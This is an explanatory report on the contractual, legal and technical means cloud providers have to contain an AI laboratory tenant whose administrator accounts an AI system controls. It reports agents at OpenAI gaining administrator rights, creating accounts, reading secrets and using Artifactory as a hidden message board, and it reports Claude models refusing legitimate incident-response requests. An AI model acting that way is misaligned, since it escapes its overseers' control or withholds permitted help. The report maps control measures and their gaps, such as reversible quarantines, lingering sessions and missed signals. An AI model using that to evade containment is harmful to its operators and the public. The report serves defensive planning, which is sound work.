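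Some large buyers accept the suspension clause. Terms on the UK government's Digital Marketplace (2026) apply AWS's suspension clause to public-sector buyers. A laboratory with a multi-billion-dollar order has more bargaining power than most government departments, so it may well have obtained a longer notice period or a named contact. It may also have insisted that suspension be a last resort, a term that could work against it if its administrators were compromised.

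### A right without a duty

Under their standard terms, AWS, Microsoft and Google "may" suspend a customer, but they do not promise to suspend one that has been compromised. Those terms would not let a laboratory that called during an attack insist on suspension. AWS's terms also state that failing to enforce a provision does not waive it, so AWS could decline to act one day and suspend the account the next.

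Section 1.3 comes closest to imposing a duty, as AWS undertakes there to implement "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. A laboratory could argue that ignoring a well-documented plea for help breaches this promise. The case would be hard to win, because the agreement makes the customer responsible for securing and backing up its own account, and AWS disclaims responsibility for unauthorised access unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement.

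A customer that wins its claim might still recover little. Under section 9, a customer generally cannot recover lost profits, the value of its content, or losses from the services being unavailable. Recovery for other losses cannot exceed the fees the customer paid for the relevant services in the preceding 12 months. This cap could be high for a laboratory that rents computing capacity on a very large scale, but most of its likely losses would be excluded before the cap applied.

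The same liability limits apply whether AWS wrongly suspends a customer or wrongly fails to, so liability to the customer gives AWS little reason to prefer either. The commercial cost of cutting off a large customer may well influence AWS more.

Third parties have even less to rely on, because the AWS agreement gives them almost no rights. A company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to demand that AWS stop an attack from a tenant's machines. The company might still sue AWS under general law, for instance for negligence. The tenant has to defend AWS against such claims and compensate it, because the tenant's indemnity covers any activity under its account.

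AWS faces somewhat greater potential liability in Europe. Since September 2025, its liability limits have not covered gross negligence or wilful misconduct where the customer contracts with AWS's European company for an account located in the EU. A European laboratory could therefore seek larger damages if AWS recklessly ignored an intruder it knew was destroying the laboratory's systems, or if it shut the laboratory down without any honest basis. A careful but mistaken suspension would probably not count as gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

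### Steps short of suspension

Suspending an entire account would stop the AI system from giving orders, but it would also shut out the laboratory's own security staff. Often a provider would do better to isolate one network, keep a disk from being erased, or refuse an order to delete backups. The contracts support some of these steps more than others.

Isolating a network is the easiest measure to justify. AWS may suspend "any portion" of its services, which seems to include blocking one network's connections. It may also suspend a single "End User", which might allow it to block one administrator's identity and leave the others working. Microsoft has less freedom because it must limit a suspension to the minimum necessary part, so it should not shut down the whole subscription if isolating one network would be enough.

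Refusing a deletion could also count as a partial suspension, in which the provider temporarily withdraws the delete function, but the provider would still need valid grounds. It's doubtful that deleting a laboratory's own backups threatens AWS's services or a third party, so AWS would probably have to cite fraud as its grounds. Oracle's wording fits better because it covers threats to a customer's data.

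If the provider refused the deletion without a valid ground, it would be failing to perform a service the customer had paid for. The damages might be small, since a customer rarely loses much money when a file survives another day. But the law requires some deletions, for instance when a person has asked a company to erase their data. A short delay would be easier to defend than an indefinite refusal.

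A provider's promises about customer content may limit how it preserves a disk. AWS promises not to access or use that content except as needed to provide or maintain its services or to comply with the law. Leaving an existing disk in place hardly counts as using its contents. It is less clear that AWS may make a second copy for later investigation, unless the laboratory asks for one. An Oracle promise reproduced by Law Insider is more helpful, because it makes customer data available during a suspension in the form it had on the suspension date.

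The separate AWS Service Terms (2026) give AWS a narrower power. If AWS reasonably believes that some of a customer's content breaks the law or a material term, it may ask the customer to remove the content, and may disable access to it after two business days. It can act without prior notice if the content could disrupt or threaten the services. AWS might use this power against a harmful program that an AI system had stored in the account. It would be less useful against a copy of the laboratory's own model, which is ordinarily lawful content wherever in the account it is stored.

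### Notice to an account the AI system controls

AWS may give notice by email to the address associated with the account at the time. The notice takes effect when AWS sends it, even if the customer never receives it. Google Cloud treats a notice as received when it emails the customer's registered address. Microsoft may give notice by email, on a website or through the portal customers use to manage the service, and counts notice as given once it makes the information available.

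On their face, these rules make a notice effective even if an AI system controls the mailbox. AWS's wording seems to cover an address that the AI system has substituted, because it refers to the address on the account at the time. A court might see it differently if the provider knew that nobody trustworthy would read the message. But such clauses are meant to protect the provider from disputes over whether anyone read a notice, and they would probably do so.

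Even legally effective notice might alert the AI system to a coming suspension without reaching the laboratory's managers. AWS can avoid giving advance warning by suspending at the moment it sends the email. Google can act immediately and explain afterwards. Microsoft would want to rely on its exception for urgent cases.

None of these clauses forbids the provider from also using an out-of-band channel, meaning one that does not depend on the suspect accounts, but the standard terms do not require it. A telephone call to a number agreed beforehand would be the obvious choice.

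Formal notice from a customer to AWS is slow. It has to go by fax, personal delivery, courier or registered post. A fax or courier letter takes effect after one business day, and registered post after three. A laboratory can still call AWS's support staff for help, and it would be unwise to wait for formal notice to take effect first. Microsoft tells customers to report possible misuse of their accounts promptly to its support team. Google Cloud also accepts email for written approvals and consents, so an AI system in control of the laboratory's email could send what appeared to be the laboratory's consent.

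### What the Parler ruling decided

The best-known US ruling on a cloud suspension is *Parler v. Amazon Web Services* (2021). Parler was a social network that ran on AWS. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the company's account the next night. AWS said it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and that Parler had not dealt with such content adequately. It promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move elsewhere.

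Parler sued and asked the federal district court in Seattle for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have restored its service while the case continued. It argued, among other things, that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the order on 21 January. She found that AWS could suspend or terminate immediately on notice if Parler was in breach, and that Parler had not denied being in breach when AWS acted. Parler had therefore not shown that its contract claim was likely to succeed.

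The decision helps providers because the court applied an immediate suspension clause as written, even though the customer's whole business depended on the service. AWS did not first have to prove its case at trial.

The Parler ruling is nevertheless a weak precedent for a compromised laboratory. A district court's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts or finally decide the claims. Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 and brought claims in a state court instead. The dispute was also about what Parler's users had posted, and nobody doubted that Parler's managers spoke for the company. A provider facing a compromised tenant may have to decide who speaks for the tenant.

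The contract has also changed since 2021, when any breach gave AWS the right to suspend, and any right to suspend let it terminate immediately. Under the 2026 text, the breach must be material, and AWS can use a right to suspend as grounds for immediate termination only if the problem cannot be remedied or has lasted 30 days after suspension. A customer in Parler's position would now have a better argument against termination, but hardly a better one against suspension.

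Courts may not issue many more rulings, because AWS now sends most disputes with customers of its US company to binding arbitration, which has no judge or jury and only limited court review. Arbitrators often decide in private, so a dispute over a suspended AI laboratory could end without any published reasoning.

### Looking inside the tenant's systems

A provider may want to examine a tenant's systems before it suspends anything. But under Section 1.4 of AWS's agreement, AWS will not access or use the customer's content except as necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law or a binding government order. The section has no exception for emergencies or suspected intruders. AWS could argue that investigating an attack on its services is part of maintaining them. That argument is persuasive if other customers are in danger, but less so if only the tenant is.

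The restriction does not cover permissions, access rules, usage policies and resource labels, which the AWS Service Terms do not count as the customer's content. AWS can therefore look at a list of new administrator roles without relying on an exception to section 1.4. This is probably more useful than reading files when administrators are compromised. Google Cloud goes further and reserves a right to review customer data and applications when it investigates a possible violation of its acceptable use policy.

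A US provider that exceeds its contract might also be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation, or to send a command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Damage includes making data or a system unavailable, which a provider does when it stops a tenant's machine. But the provider owns the equipment and the customer has agreed to the suspension clause, so a suspension within the clause looks safe.

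Logging in to the tenant's machine is riskier than stopping it from outside. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for an improper purpose. The court left open whether a contract alone can put files off limits. If it can, an unauthorised inspection that breaks a promise such as AWS's section 1.4 might be more than a breach of contract. Consent from someone entitled to speak for the laboratory would remove most of the risk.

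### Telling someone else

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is stricter about disclosure than about inspection. The Act exempts access authorised by the provider of a communications service from its ban on unauthorised access to stored communications. But a company that offers storage or computing to the public may not knowingly disclose the contents of communications it holds for a customer unless an exception applies. (Live traffic comes under a different law, the Wiretap Act, which has its own exceptions for providers.)

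One exception allows disclosure with the customer's consent. The customer is the company that holds the account, so a compromised administrator should not be able to veto a disclosure that the company's management has approved. Another exception allows disclosures necessary to provide the service or to protect the provider's own rights and property. AWS could use this exception to defend its own systems, but not to protect the customer's property or the public.

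The emergency exception allows a provider to give relevant communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception does not require the provider to disclose them, nor does it permit the provider to send them to another cloud company whose machines are under attack. The events at OpenAI in July 2026 would probably not have qualified, since stolen credentials and altered servers do not in themselves endanger anyone's life. Evidence that an AI system was helping someone release a pathogen would be a much clearer case.

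The Act treats records about a customer differently from the contents of the customer's communications. These records might include when an account was used and the addresses from which people connected. A provider may give them to a private company without relying on an exception, but it needs an exception or legal process to give them to the government. It could therefore share the records with another provider to warn of an attack more freely than it could give them to the police, although its contract or privacy policy may restrict both.

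The Act applies less clearly to an AI model. A dataset that a laboratory uploads for storage resembles the material the law was written to protect. Model weights created on the provider's machines during training are less obviously communications that the customer sent. A cautious provider would probably treat them as protected, because wrongly treating them as unprotected could lead to a lawsuit and damage customers' trust.

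AWS's contract appears to allow fewer disclosures than the Stored Communications Act. Section 1.4 forbids AWS from disclosing a customer's content except as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. The Act permits emergency disclosures but does not require them, so on a literal reading AWS has promised not to make them. A court might be reluctant to punish a disclosure that saved lives, but a provider's lawyers would have to decide quickly whether to rely on that.

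The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the provider further when personal data is involved. The laboratory is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the cloud company is the processor, which acts for it. Under Article 28, a processor may generally handle the data only on the controller's documented instructions. AWS's data processing addendum counts orders given through its console and programming interfaces as such instructions. A deletion ordered by a compromised administrator would therefore look like a documented instruction, although the provider could argue that it did not come from the controller.

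The regulation also requires processors to protect personal data against unauthorised access and unlawful destruction, so the provider has a legitimate reason to hesitate over a suspicious deletion. Once the provider becomes aware of a personal data breach, it must notify the controller without undue delay. This duty is more definite than anything in the standard suspension clauses, but it too depends on the provider reaching someone at the laboratory who is not compromised.

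Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting provider to promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. US law would generally let the provider choose whether to report. The European duty depends on a suspected crime, and an AI system acting with no person directing it may not have committed one.

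## What can a provider stop, and what can it not see?

Contract terms aside, a provider can act against a compromised tenant with steps ranging from disabling one key to cutting the power to a building. Larger steps stop more, but they destroy more evidence and shut out more of the laboratory's own staff. A tenant administrator can usually reverse a step that changes a setting inside the tenant's account, but not one that takes effect in equipment or software only the provider controls.

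### Disabling a key

Google Cloud automatically disables a service account key (a long-term key that a program uses to identify itself) when it finds one in a public place such as a code repository. Liu and Martucci (2024) announced in *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys* that this would be the default for new and existing customers from 16 June 2024. Google notifies the project's owners and the customer's security contacts. The change also appears in the customer's audit log under a Google system identity, according to Datadog's *Google Cloud exposed service account key*.

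A tenant's organisation administrators can opt out by choosing a setting under which Google disables a leaked key only if someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* explains that ordinary project owners and editors lack permission to change such settings. An intruder would therefore need fairly senior rights to opt out. Re-enabling a key after Google has disabled it looks easier. Google Cloud's *Disable and enable service account keys* says customers can enable a disabled key at any time, which seems to include a key that Google disabled.

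Disabling a key destroys hardly any evidence, but machines that are already on keep running, and many existing sessions stay open. According to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, these sessions last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, with a default of 12 hours. AWS checks permissions on every request, so removing the permissions behind a session makes it useless within minutes.

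A tenant can also revoke all current sessions of a role, but this doesn't affect anyone who assumes the role more than about 30 seconds later, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. Revocation is therefore of little use while an AI system can still assume the role.

### Denying control-plane requests

Unlike Google, AWS leaves a leaked key working, because disabling it might break the customer's production systems, but it restricts what the key's holder can do. It then opens a support case, emails the customer's security contact and posts a notice in the customer's account.

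The restriction is a policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3, which AWS attaches to the user whose key leaked. As of AWS's latest edit, on 16 March 2026, it blocks about a hundred kinds of request. The user can no longer start servers, create users or keys, read or delete files in AWS's main storage service, run commercial AI models through AWS, or schedule the deletion of encryption keys.

AWS says the policy is meant to limit fraud that leads to unauthorised charges, "while not impacting the existing resources". That suits a company that would otherwise pay for computing someone else runs with its stolen key, but it is less useful to a laboratory, because the laboratory's main worry may be a copy of its model that is already running. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* criticises the policy for allowing damaging actions.

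The policy blocks the quarantined user from detaching it, but another administrator in the same tenant can remove it. AWS asks customers to leave the policy in place and follow the instructions in the support case, while Trend Micro's *Check for IAM users with compromised credentials* gives the steps for removing it. The quarantine can therefore contain one stolen key, but not an AI system that controls several administrator accounts. It also doesn't work on an account's root user, because AWS does not let anyone edit that user's permissions.

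Many customers leave leaked keys active, even after AWS quarantines them. In August 2026, the security company Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked publicly over the previous four years. According to its *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), 88 percent still worked. Of the 7,590 working keys that belonged to ordinary users, 929 carried a quarantine policy. On 112 of those, the policy was the original version, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had left them in quarantine for about three years or more.

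These figures need some care because a key counts as working in this test if AWS recognises it, even if AWS then refuses most of its requests. The median account that Truffle Security could check had spent three cents in the previous month, so many of these keys probably belong to abandoned experiments. The company also published the results to launch a product. Still, 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's account, and 130 were root keys for organisations' management accounts.

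In ITPro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026), an AWS spokesperson said the company applies quarantine policies to reduce customers' risks "without disrupting their IT environment". Customers who want a firmer response have to build one. The UK Ministry of Justice's *IAM exposed credential response* describes a program the ministry runs in its own AWS account, which disables an exposed key, attaches a stricter quarantine and alerts an engineer. This is enough for an ordinary leak, but a hostile administrator could presumably switch the program off.

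Both companies' automatic schemes also depend on the key having become public, so they might not have reacted to the keys that agents took from OpenAI's private secrets store in July 2026.

A provider could go further and refuse every request from the tenant's identities. AWS publishes a policy that denies everything, but a tenant administrator can remove it from an account. AWS also operates the service that checks each request, so it could presumably impose a block there that no tenant could lift. It is unclear whether AWS has a ready-made tool for doing this without suspending the account. Even with such a block, an AI system on machines that were already running would keep whatever access it had inside them.

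### Isolating a network

Blocking a machine's network connections prevents a model on it from sending out its weights or attacking anyone else. The model can still run computations and alter or delete files on that machine.

On AWS, the usual tool is a security group, a set of firewall rules attached to a machine. AWS's *Source containment* warns customers that changing the group blocks new connections but does not end existing connections that the group is tracking. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, AWS by default drops an idle connection after 350 seconds on most of the newest generation of servers, and after 432,000 seconds (five days) on all others, including the P6e-GB200, a machine built for AI work. A connection in constant use could last longer.

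A responder who needs to cut existing connections immediately can instead use a network access control list, which is a set of rules for a subnet (a section of the tenant's network). The list covers only traffic that enters or leaves the subnet, so machines within the subnet can still reach one another. This is a serious limit for a training cluster, which may have hundreds of machines in the same subnet.

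Isolating a machine preserves more evidence than any step that turns it off, because memory and disks stay as they are. AWS's published procedures for customers differ on when to isolate. In *Automate incident response and forensics*, the responder copies the memory and disks before isolating the machine. In another, the responder copies the disks, isolates the machine, protects it against accidental termination, and then copies the memory. The second order seems better against an AI system that could move elsewhere during the minutes it takes to copy memory.

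AWS also offers an automated procedure that isolates a machine and saves its old firewall settings so that the customer can restore them later. One of the customer's administrators could restore them too early, out of malice or because she believed a forged message that the emergency was over. To prevent this, the provider would have to block the traffic in its own network equipment.

### Stopping machines and freezing storage

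A provider can stop a virtual machine through the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among tenants. This ends everything the virtual machine was computing and erases its memory, which may hold the best record of what an AI system was doing, including programs it never saved to disk. Storage attached over the network survives, but data on temporary disks inside the physical machine is often lost. A training run also loses its progress since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

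Some hypervisors can pause a machine and keep its memory, which would be preferable. Pausing is harder when the machine uses AI accelerators, because they have their own memory and constantly exchange data with other machines.

A tenant administrator can restart a stopped machine within minutes unless the provider also refuses requests to start machines. Many systems automatically replace a machine that disappears, so the tenant's own automation may also undo the shutdown. The provider should therefore deny control-plane requests before it stops anything.

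A provider can freeze storage by blocking deletions and changes, which protects backups and evidence, or by blocking reads, which prevents an intruder from copying model weights it has not yet taken. Neither affects a model that is already running, because its weights are in the accelerators' memory, and neither recovers a copy the intruder has already taken. If the tenant writes its logs to the frozen storage, new entries will fail and that evidence can be lost.

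A tenant can prepare for some of this itself. AWS's storage service has a mode in which nobody, including the root user, can delete a protected file before a set date. A laboratory that used this mode for backups and logs would depend much less on the provider to refuse a malicious deletion during an attack.

### Suspending an account and cutting power

Suspension shuts out every administrator, including honest ones, and only the provider can lift it. A provider may be slow to suspend an account over a leaked key. Columbia University's *AWS API Key Compromised* reproduces an AWS notice warning that the account may be suspended if the customer does not respond or follow the recommended steps within five days, though AWS's agreement allows it to act much faster. Five days may be reasonable for a forgotten key, but the agents at OpenAI took over a machine within four hours of the first alert.

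A laboratory should also find out what its provider does to running machines during a suspension. The provider could block all sign-ins and leave the machines on, which would shut out the laboratory's responders without stopping the model. Or it could shut the machines down and lose what was in memory. Stored logs and disks should survive either way, but the laboratory cannot examine them until the provider gives it access.

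Cutting power ends all computation on the affected hardware, whatever software is running there and whoever controls it. But it also erases the contents of memory, can corrupt files, and interrupts service for other tenants on the same circuits. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the main supply fails, so someone has to disconnect those as well.

Cutting the power does not affect stolen credentials or copies of the model elsewhere. Servers may also restart automatically when the power returns, with the intruder's programs still on their disks. A provider would want to keep the servers off the network until someone trustworthy had examined or erased them.

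### What the tenant rents

The provider has the most control over virtual machines, because its hypervisor runs them. It can stop one machine, copy its disk or block its traffic without affecting other customers' machines.

In a managed cluster, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents became administrators, the provider can stop the central software. This prevents new containers from starting, but existing ones generally keep running on the worker machines. Stopping a single container may achieve nothing, because the cluster is built to replace containers that fail. The provider would usually have to stop or isolate the worker machines. If those are virtual machines, the provider has the same controls over them as over any others.

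With bare metal, the tenant rents whole physical servers and runs its own software directly on them. The provider has no hypervisor through which to pause a server or copy its memory. It can still block traffic at its network switches, and most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer through which an operator can turn them off remotely. To read data on a server's internal disks, the provider must remove the disks or restart the server under its own software, and encryption may make the data unreadable either way.

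Leading laboratories often prefer to rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the neocloud's operators only read-only access to the operators' own systems, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026). Limiting access this way is a sensible defence against a careless or compromised provider, but it could mean that the provider's engineers can watch an attack but not change anything. The laboratory would then need to agree beforehand on a way to give them more access in an emergency.

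When a laboratory leases a whole data centre and fills it with its own servers, the provider is more like a landlord. It supplies the building, power, cooling and perhaps the outside network lines. It has no control plane for the servers and no list of the tenant's administrators. It can disconnect the lines, lock the doors and cut the power, but it can't single out a bad machine unless it can match that machine to a physical rack.

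A single provider may divide these powers among several companies. Northern Data, a German company, rents out AI accelerators through its Taiga Cloud business. According to BTW Media, an Irish subsidiary sells the service, a Norwegian one manages the sites in Norway, and an outside firm, Gcore, supplies much of the software that allocates machines. Turning off one customer's servers could involve people at all three.

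Taiga's customers have to ask its support staff to add or remove users. This could slow an AI system attempting to create new accounts, although it might try to deceive the support staff. Taiga also warns that deleting a user does not stop the machines that are running. Its standard support is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, so a customer with only that support who got an alert on a Sunday, as OpenAI did, would have to wait until Monday morning.

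### What the provider cannot read

Several technologies prevent a provider from seeing what its customers are doing, and customers with valuable data often insist on them. These technologies do much less to stop the provider from turning a machine off.

AWS's current servers use a design called Nitro, which moves most of the management work onto separate hardware. AWS states that its staff have no way to log in to these hosts or read a customer's memory. They can give only a limited set of commands, which AWS authenticates and records. These commands must include starting and stopping machines, or AWS could not run the service. AWS could therefore stop a suspicious workload without being able to find out what it was.

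Confidential computing goes further by removing the customer's need to trust the provider's software. The processor encrypts a workload's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the hypervisor can measure how much memory the workload uses but can't read the contents. Before sending in anything secret, the customer can request a signed statement from the chip of what software has started, which is called attestation. Some recent AI accelerators offer similar protection, so a laboratory can keep its model's weights unreadable to the provider while the model runs.

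The makers of these chips generally do not promise that a protected workload will keep running. The hypervisor still decides how much processor time the workload gets, and the provider still controls the electricity. The chips are designed to keep the workload secret and guard against tampering, and the provider can refuse to run it without compromising either protection. But the provider's copy of the workload's memory would be useless as evidence unless someone with the right keys could read it.

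A customer can also keep the encryption keys for its stored data on its own device, outside the provider. Each time the cloud service needs to decrypt data, it sends a request to that device, and the customer can refuse. The provider can still copy the encrypted data, prevent anyone from deleting it, or destroy it, but it can't read the data without the customer's help.

If the AI system also controls the device that stores customer-held keys, it could destroy them and make the provider's frozen copy unreadable to everyone. For most of the keys it holds, AWS waits at least seven days before carrying out a deletion, and its quarantine policy blocks requests to schedule one. A laboratory that holds its own keys has to supply an equivalent delay, and probably keep an offline copy of the keys. Withdrawing a key also wouldn't immediately stop a running model, because the machine has already unlocked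 the data it needs.

With all these protections in place, a provider could see the number of machines, their electricity use, the volume of traffic and the requests to its control plane. It could not see whether a cluster was training a new model or running a stolen copy of an existing one. The provider would keep almost all of its power to act, but it would have to rely more on other people's evidence when deciding whether to use it.

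### Whether the provider is secure

All of this assumes that the provider is more secure than the tenant. In October 2026, at least nine platforms that host software or supply AI models for developers disclosed security incidents, according to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), an article for the security company Wiz. The nine included Fireworks AI, Lightning AI, Railway, Warp and Zeabur, which is closing because of its breach. By 3 November, Wiz had added three more, including Brev, which Nvidia owns.

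Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced their incidents to someone gaining access to credentials. Railway believed that the intruders had gained extra privileges in the systems that build its software, and Warp suspected an outside supplier. Fireworks AI, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of an attack by a swarm of AI agents. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw that connected the incidents, and most of the companies were still investigating, so it is too early to call them one campaign or to treat the agents' role as settled.

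Wiz followed two stolen keys that belonged to the platforms' business customers, and someone tested each one within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Four days later, an intruder used one of them to make about 800,000 requests to AI models over 30 hours before someone dealt with the key. A laboratory that stores its cloud keys with such a platform could therefore lose an administrator account without any failure in its own systems.

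These are mostly smaller platforms for developers, and their record is only indirect evidence about companies that rent out large training clusters. SemiAnalysis's tests are more relevant. Between April and July 2026, its staff extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers for a rating exercise. On some clusters, they could see information about other tenants or read their data. On some shared machines, they also broke out of their own container or virtual machine.

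At one provider, testers used two accounts of their own to show that several weaknesses together allowed one tenant to run code in another tenant's space. The provider eventually fixed this. Another provider's monitoring system relied on one access key that gave read access to every customer's logs and measurements, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency. At a third, a single key belonging to the provider gave full control of every server in the cluster.

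The last two weaknesses would matter most in an emergency. An AI system that obtained the monitoring key could see what the provider saw of the attack, and one that obtained the server key would have the same access as the provider's engineers. Nanos and colleagues also found a server whose network card the tenant could control. Such cards often keep customers separate from one another, so a provider that tried to isolate a network through one might be relying on equipment the intruder had already altered.

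The article gives better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. SemiAnalysis, which sells research on this industry, chose the most striking examples. Its testers used known weaknesses and found no new ones, and every provider either confirmed a repair or let them verify it. The largest clouds had flaws too, as some of Microsoft's test machines had outdated driver software. Even so, a laboratory should not rely on a contract alone as evidence that a neocloud can isolate a hostile tenant.

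### Whether the provider is independent

A provider may also use the suspect laboratory's models in its own work. Cloud companies increasingly use AI to write configuration code, sort alerts and answer support requests. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft launched Security Copilot, an assistant for security analysts built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A provider that sends its alerts through a laboratory's model would be using that model to help judge evidence against that laboratory's systems. This doesn't mean that Microsoft would need an OpenAI model to stop a machine.

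The danger depends mostly on what the model is allowed to do. If it only summarises alerts, the worst likely result is a missed or misleading summary, and an analyst can check the original records. If it is an agent with administrator rights over the provider's control plane, the same fault that affected the laboratory's systems might affect the provider's. The provider would then need to remove the agent's rights first, because the agent could otherwise reverse a block that no tenant could.

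The laboratory might also shut down its models during the emergency, as OpenAI did with one family in July, and leave the provider without a tool its analysts use every day. Or a model might refuse to help. According to Nanos and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude models refused Hugging Face's requests while it was responding to the July attack, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Anyone can run that model on their own machines because its weights are public.

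A provider could prepare by keeping a second model from an unrelated developer, on hardware that the suspect laboratory doesn't control. It should also make sure that there are always engineers on duty who remember how to carry out the basic steps that don't require AI, such as blocking a network or turning off a server, by hand.

### One tenant, three kinds of capacity

Suppose a laboratory rents 200 virtual machines and 1,000 bare-metal servers from one provider. It also leases a building from that provider to house 5,000 servers that the laboratory owns. An AI system is using the credentials of an administrator who has full rights over the rented machines and can log in to every server. The laboratory's head of security has convinced the provider to help. In the table, the provider rather than the laboratory applies each step after the first.

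| Step | Virtual machines | Bare-metal servers | Leased site | Evidence lost | Can a tenant administrator reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the stolen key | New requests with the key fail; machines and other sessions continue | Orders through the provider's portal fail; logins on the servers still work | No effect | Almost none | Yes, from another administrator account |
| Deny all control-plane requests | Nobody can create, change or delete machines; existing ones continue | The same for rented servers; software on them continues | No effect, because the laboratory runs its own control software | Almost none | No, if the block is in the provider's systems |
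| Isolate the network | Traffic stops for chosen machines; computing continues | Traffic stops at the switches; computing continues | Outside lines go dead if the provider supplies them; servers can still reach one another | Later network activity | No, if the block is in the provider's equipment |
| Stop machines | The hypervisor stops chosen machines | The management controllers turn off chosen servers | Not possible remotely | Memory, some temporary disks, unsaved training progress | Yes, unless the provider also refuses restarts |
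| Freeze storage | Provider copies disks and refuses deletions; running models continue | Works for storage on the provider's network, but not for disks inside the servers | No effect | New logs, if they go to frozen storage | No, if the provider enforces it |
| Suspend the account | All administrators lose access; the fate of running machines depends on the provider | The same | No effect on the servers | Memory, if machines stop | No |
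| Cut power | Stops the machines but may hit other tenants | Stops whole racks | Stops all 5,000 servers once the batteries and generators are off | Memory and unsaved work | Not unless the tenant can operate the power equipment |

For the rented machines, the provider would do best to deny control-plane requests and isolate the network first, then copy the disks it can reach, and then stop the machines. This order limits the intruder quickly and keeps most of the evidence. On the bare-metal servers, the laboratory's own responders would have to capture the memory through a connection that the provider leaves open for them.

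None of these steps would stop the 5,000 servers in the leased building, where most of the computing capacity is. If an AI system has already copied the model there, stopping the other 1,200 machines might achieve very little. The provider could disconnect the outside lines within minutes. It would then need either the laboratory's staff to shut down the servers or its own engineers to cut the power. It should find out beforehand which engineers can do that on a Sunday morning, and whether any of the laboratory's administrator accounts can turn the power back on.

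## What would tell a provider that a customer is compromised?

Before a provider cuts off a customer's network or stops its machines, it needs some reason to believe that the customer has lost control of an administrator account. The provider can gather evidence without reading the customer's files, because every command to the control plane passes through the provider's systems. But in an ordinary week, an AI laboratory issues many of the same commands that a compromised account would, so most alarms about the laboratory are likely to be false.

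### What the provider can see

A provider can see who signs in to an account, from which network and by what method. It can also see changes to permissions, new administrator identities, and settings that open a private system to the internet. It measures how much computing capacity, storage and network traffic each tenant uses, and it receives every request to delete a machine, disk or backup.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated an intrusion in 2026 that left many records of this kind. According to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, which describes a Google report of 8 September, the intruder entered an organisation's Google Cloud environment with an access token that a developer had accidentally exposed. The intruder switched on a commercial AI service, created a machine identity with editor rights and changed the firewall so that outsiders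 could connect. They also requested a larger allowance of Nvidia chips and ran several large machines at the victim's expense.

Each of these steps required a request to the provider's control plane. A provider might reasonably ignore any one request, but the full series would be hard to explain as legitimate use in an account that had never used AI services. SecurityBrief US reports that Google disrupted several such campaigns by disabling their accounts and other connected assets.

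On 19 July 2026, OpenAI's provider might have noticed the unusual identity requests, the reading of stored secrets and the new load balancers, because all three involved cloud services. It would probably have missed the administrator accounts that agents created inside Artifactory.

The provider holds these records, but its staff may not be looking at them. The shared-responsibility model leaves most of the monitoring to the customer, and an intruder may have locked out the customer's security staff.

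### Why a laboratory's ordinary work looks suspicious

Most companies use the cloud in fairly regular ways. A retailer's administrators might sign in during office hours and add a few servers before a holiday, so a provider could reasonably worry if the retailer rented 500 AI accelerators at 3 a.m. But an AI laboratory might rent that many at that hour because a training run was ready to start.

Laboratories also use many automated agents, which sign in at all hours and may create identities for other programs. Some of their research tests whether models can attack computer systems, which produces real attack traffic that the laboratory has approved.

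| Signal | What might worry a provider | An ordinary explanation at a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | An administrator connects from an unfamiliar network at night | An automated job is running on newly rented machines |
| Permission changes | A role gains rights over the whole account | An engineer is trying to get a stalled job working |
| New administrator identities | Several appear within an hour | A deployment tool is setting up a new project |
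| Network exposure | A private system becomes reachable from the internet | A team is opening a demonstration to outside testers |
| Resource use | Hundreds of machines start without warning | A training run or a large evaluation is beginning |
| Deletion requests | Many stored files disappear at once | The laboratory is clearing out old checkpoints to save money |

A provider could learn what is normal for each tenant, but a laboratory's normal level of activity may change every time it starts a new project. Even a busy laboratory rarely signs in as the root user, changes the account's recovery address or removes several human administrators in one afternoon, so these events should remain useful signals. A provider could give them much more weight than a jump in computing use. However, an AI system could do a great deal of damage with ordinary administrator rights without triggering any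 of these signals.

### OpenAI's alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a warning 22 days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI writes that on 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool reported a port sweep in its research environment, in which a program tried many network connection points to see which would respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

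Agents had become administrators of Artifactory only the day before. Responders did not realise this until 5 July, eight days after the port sweep, when they received a second alert and found an unauthorised user account and altered settings.

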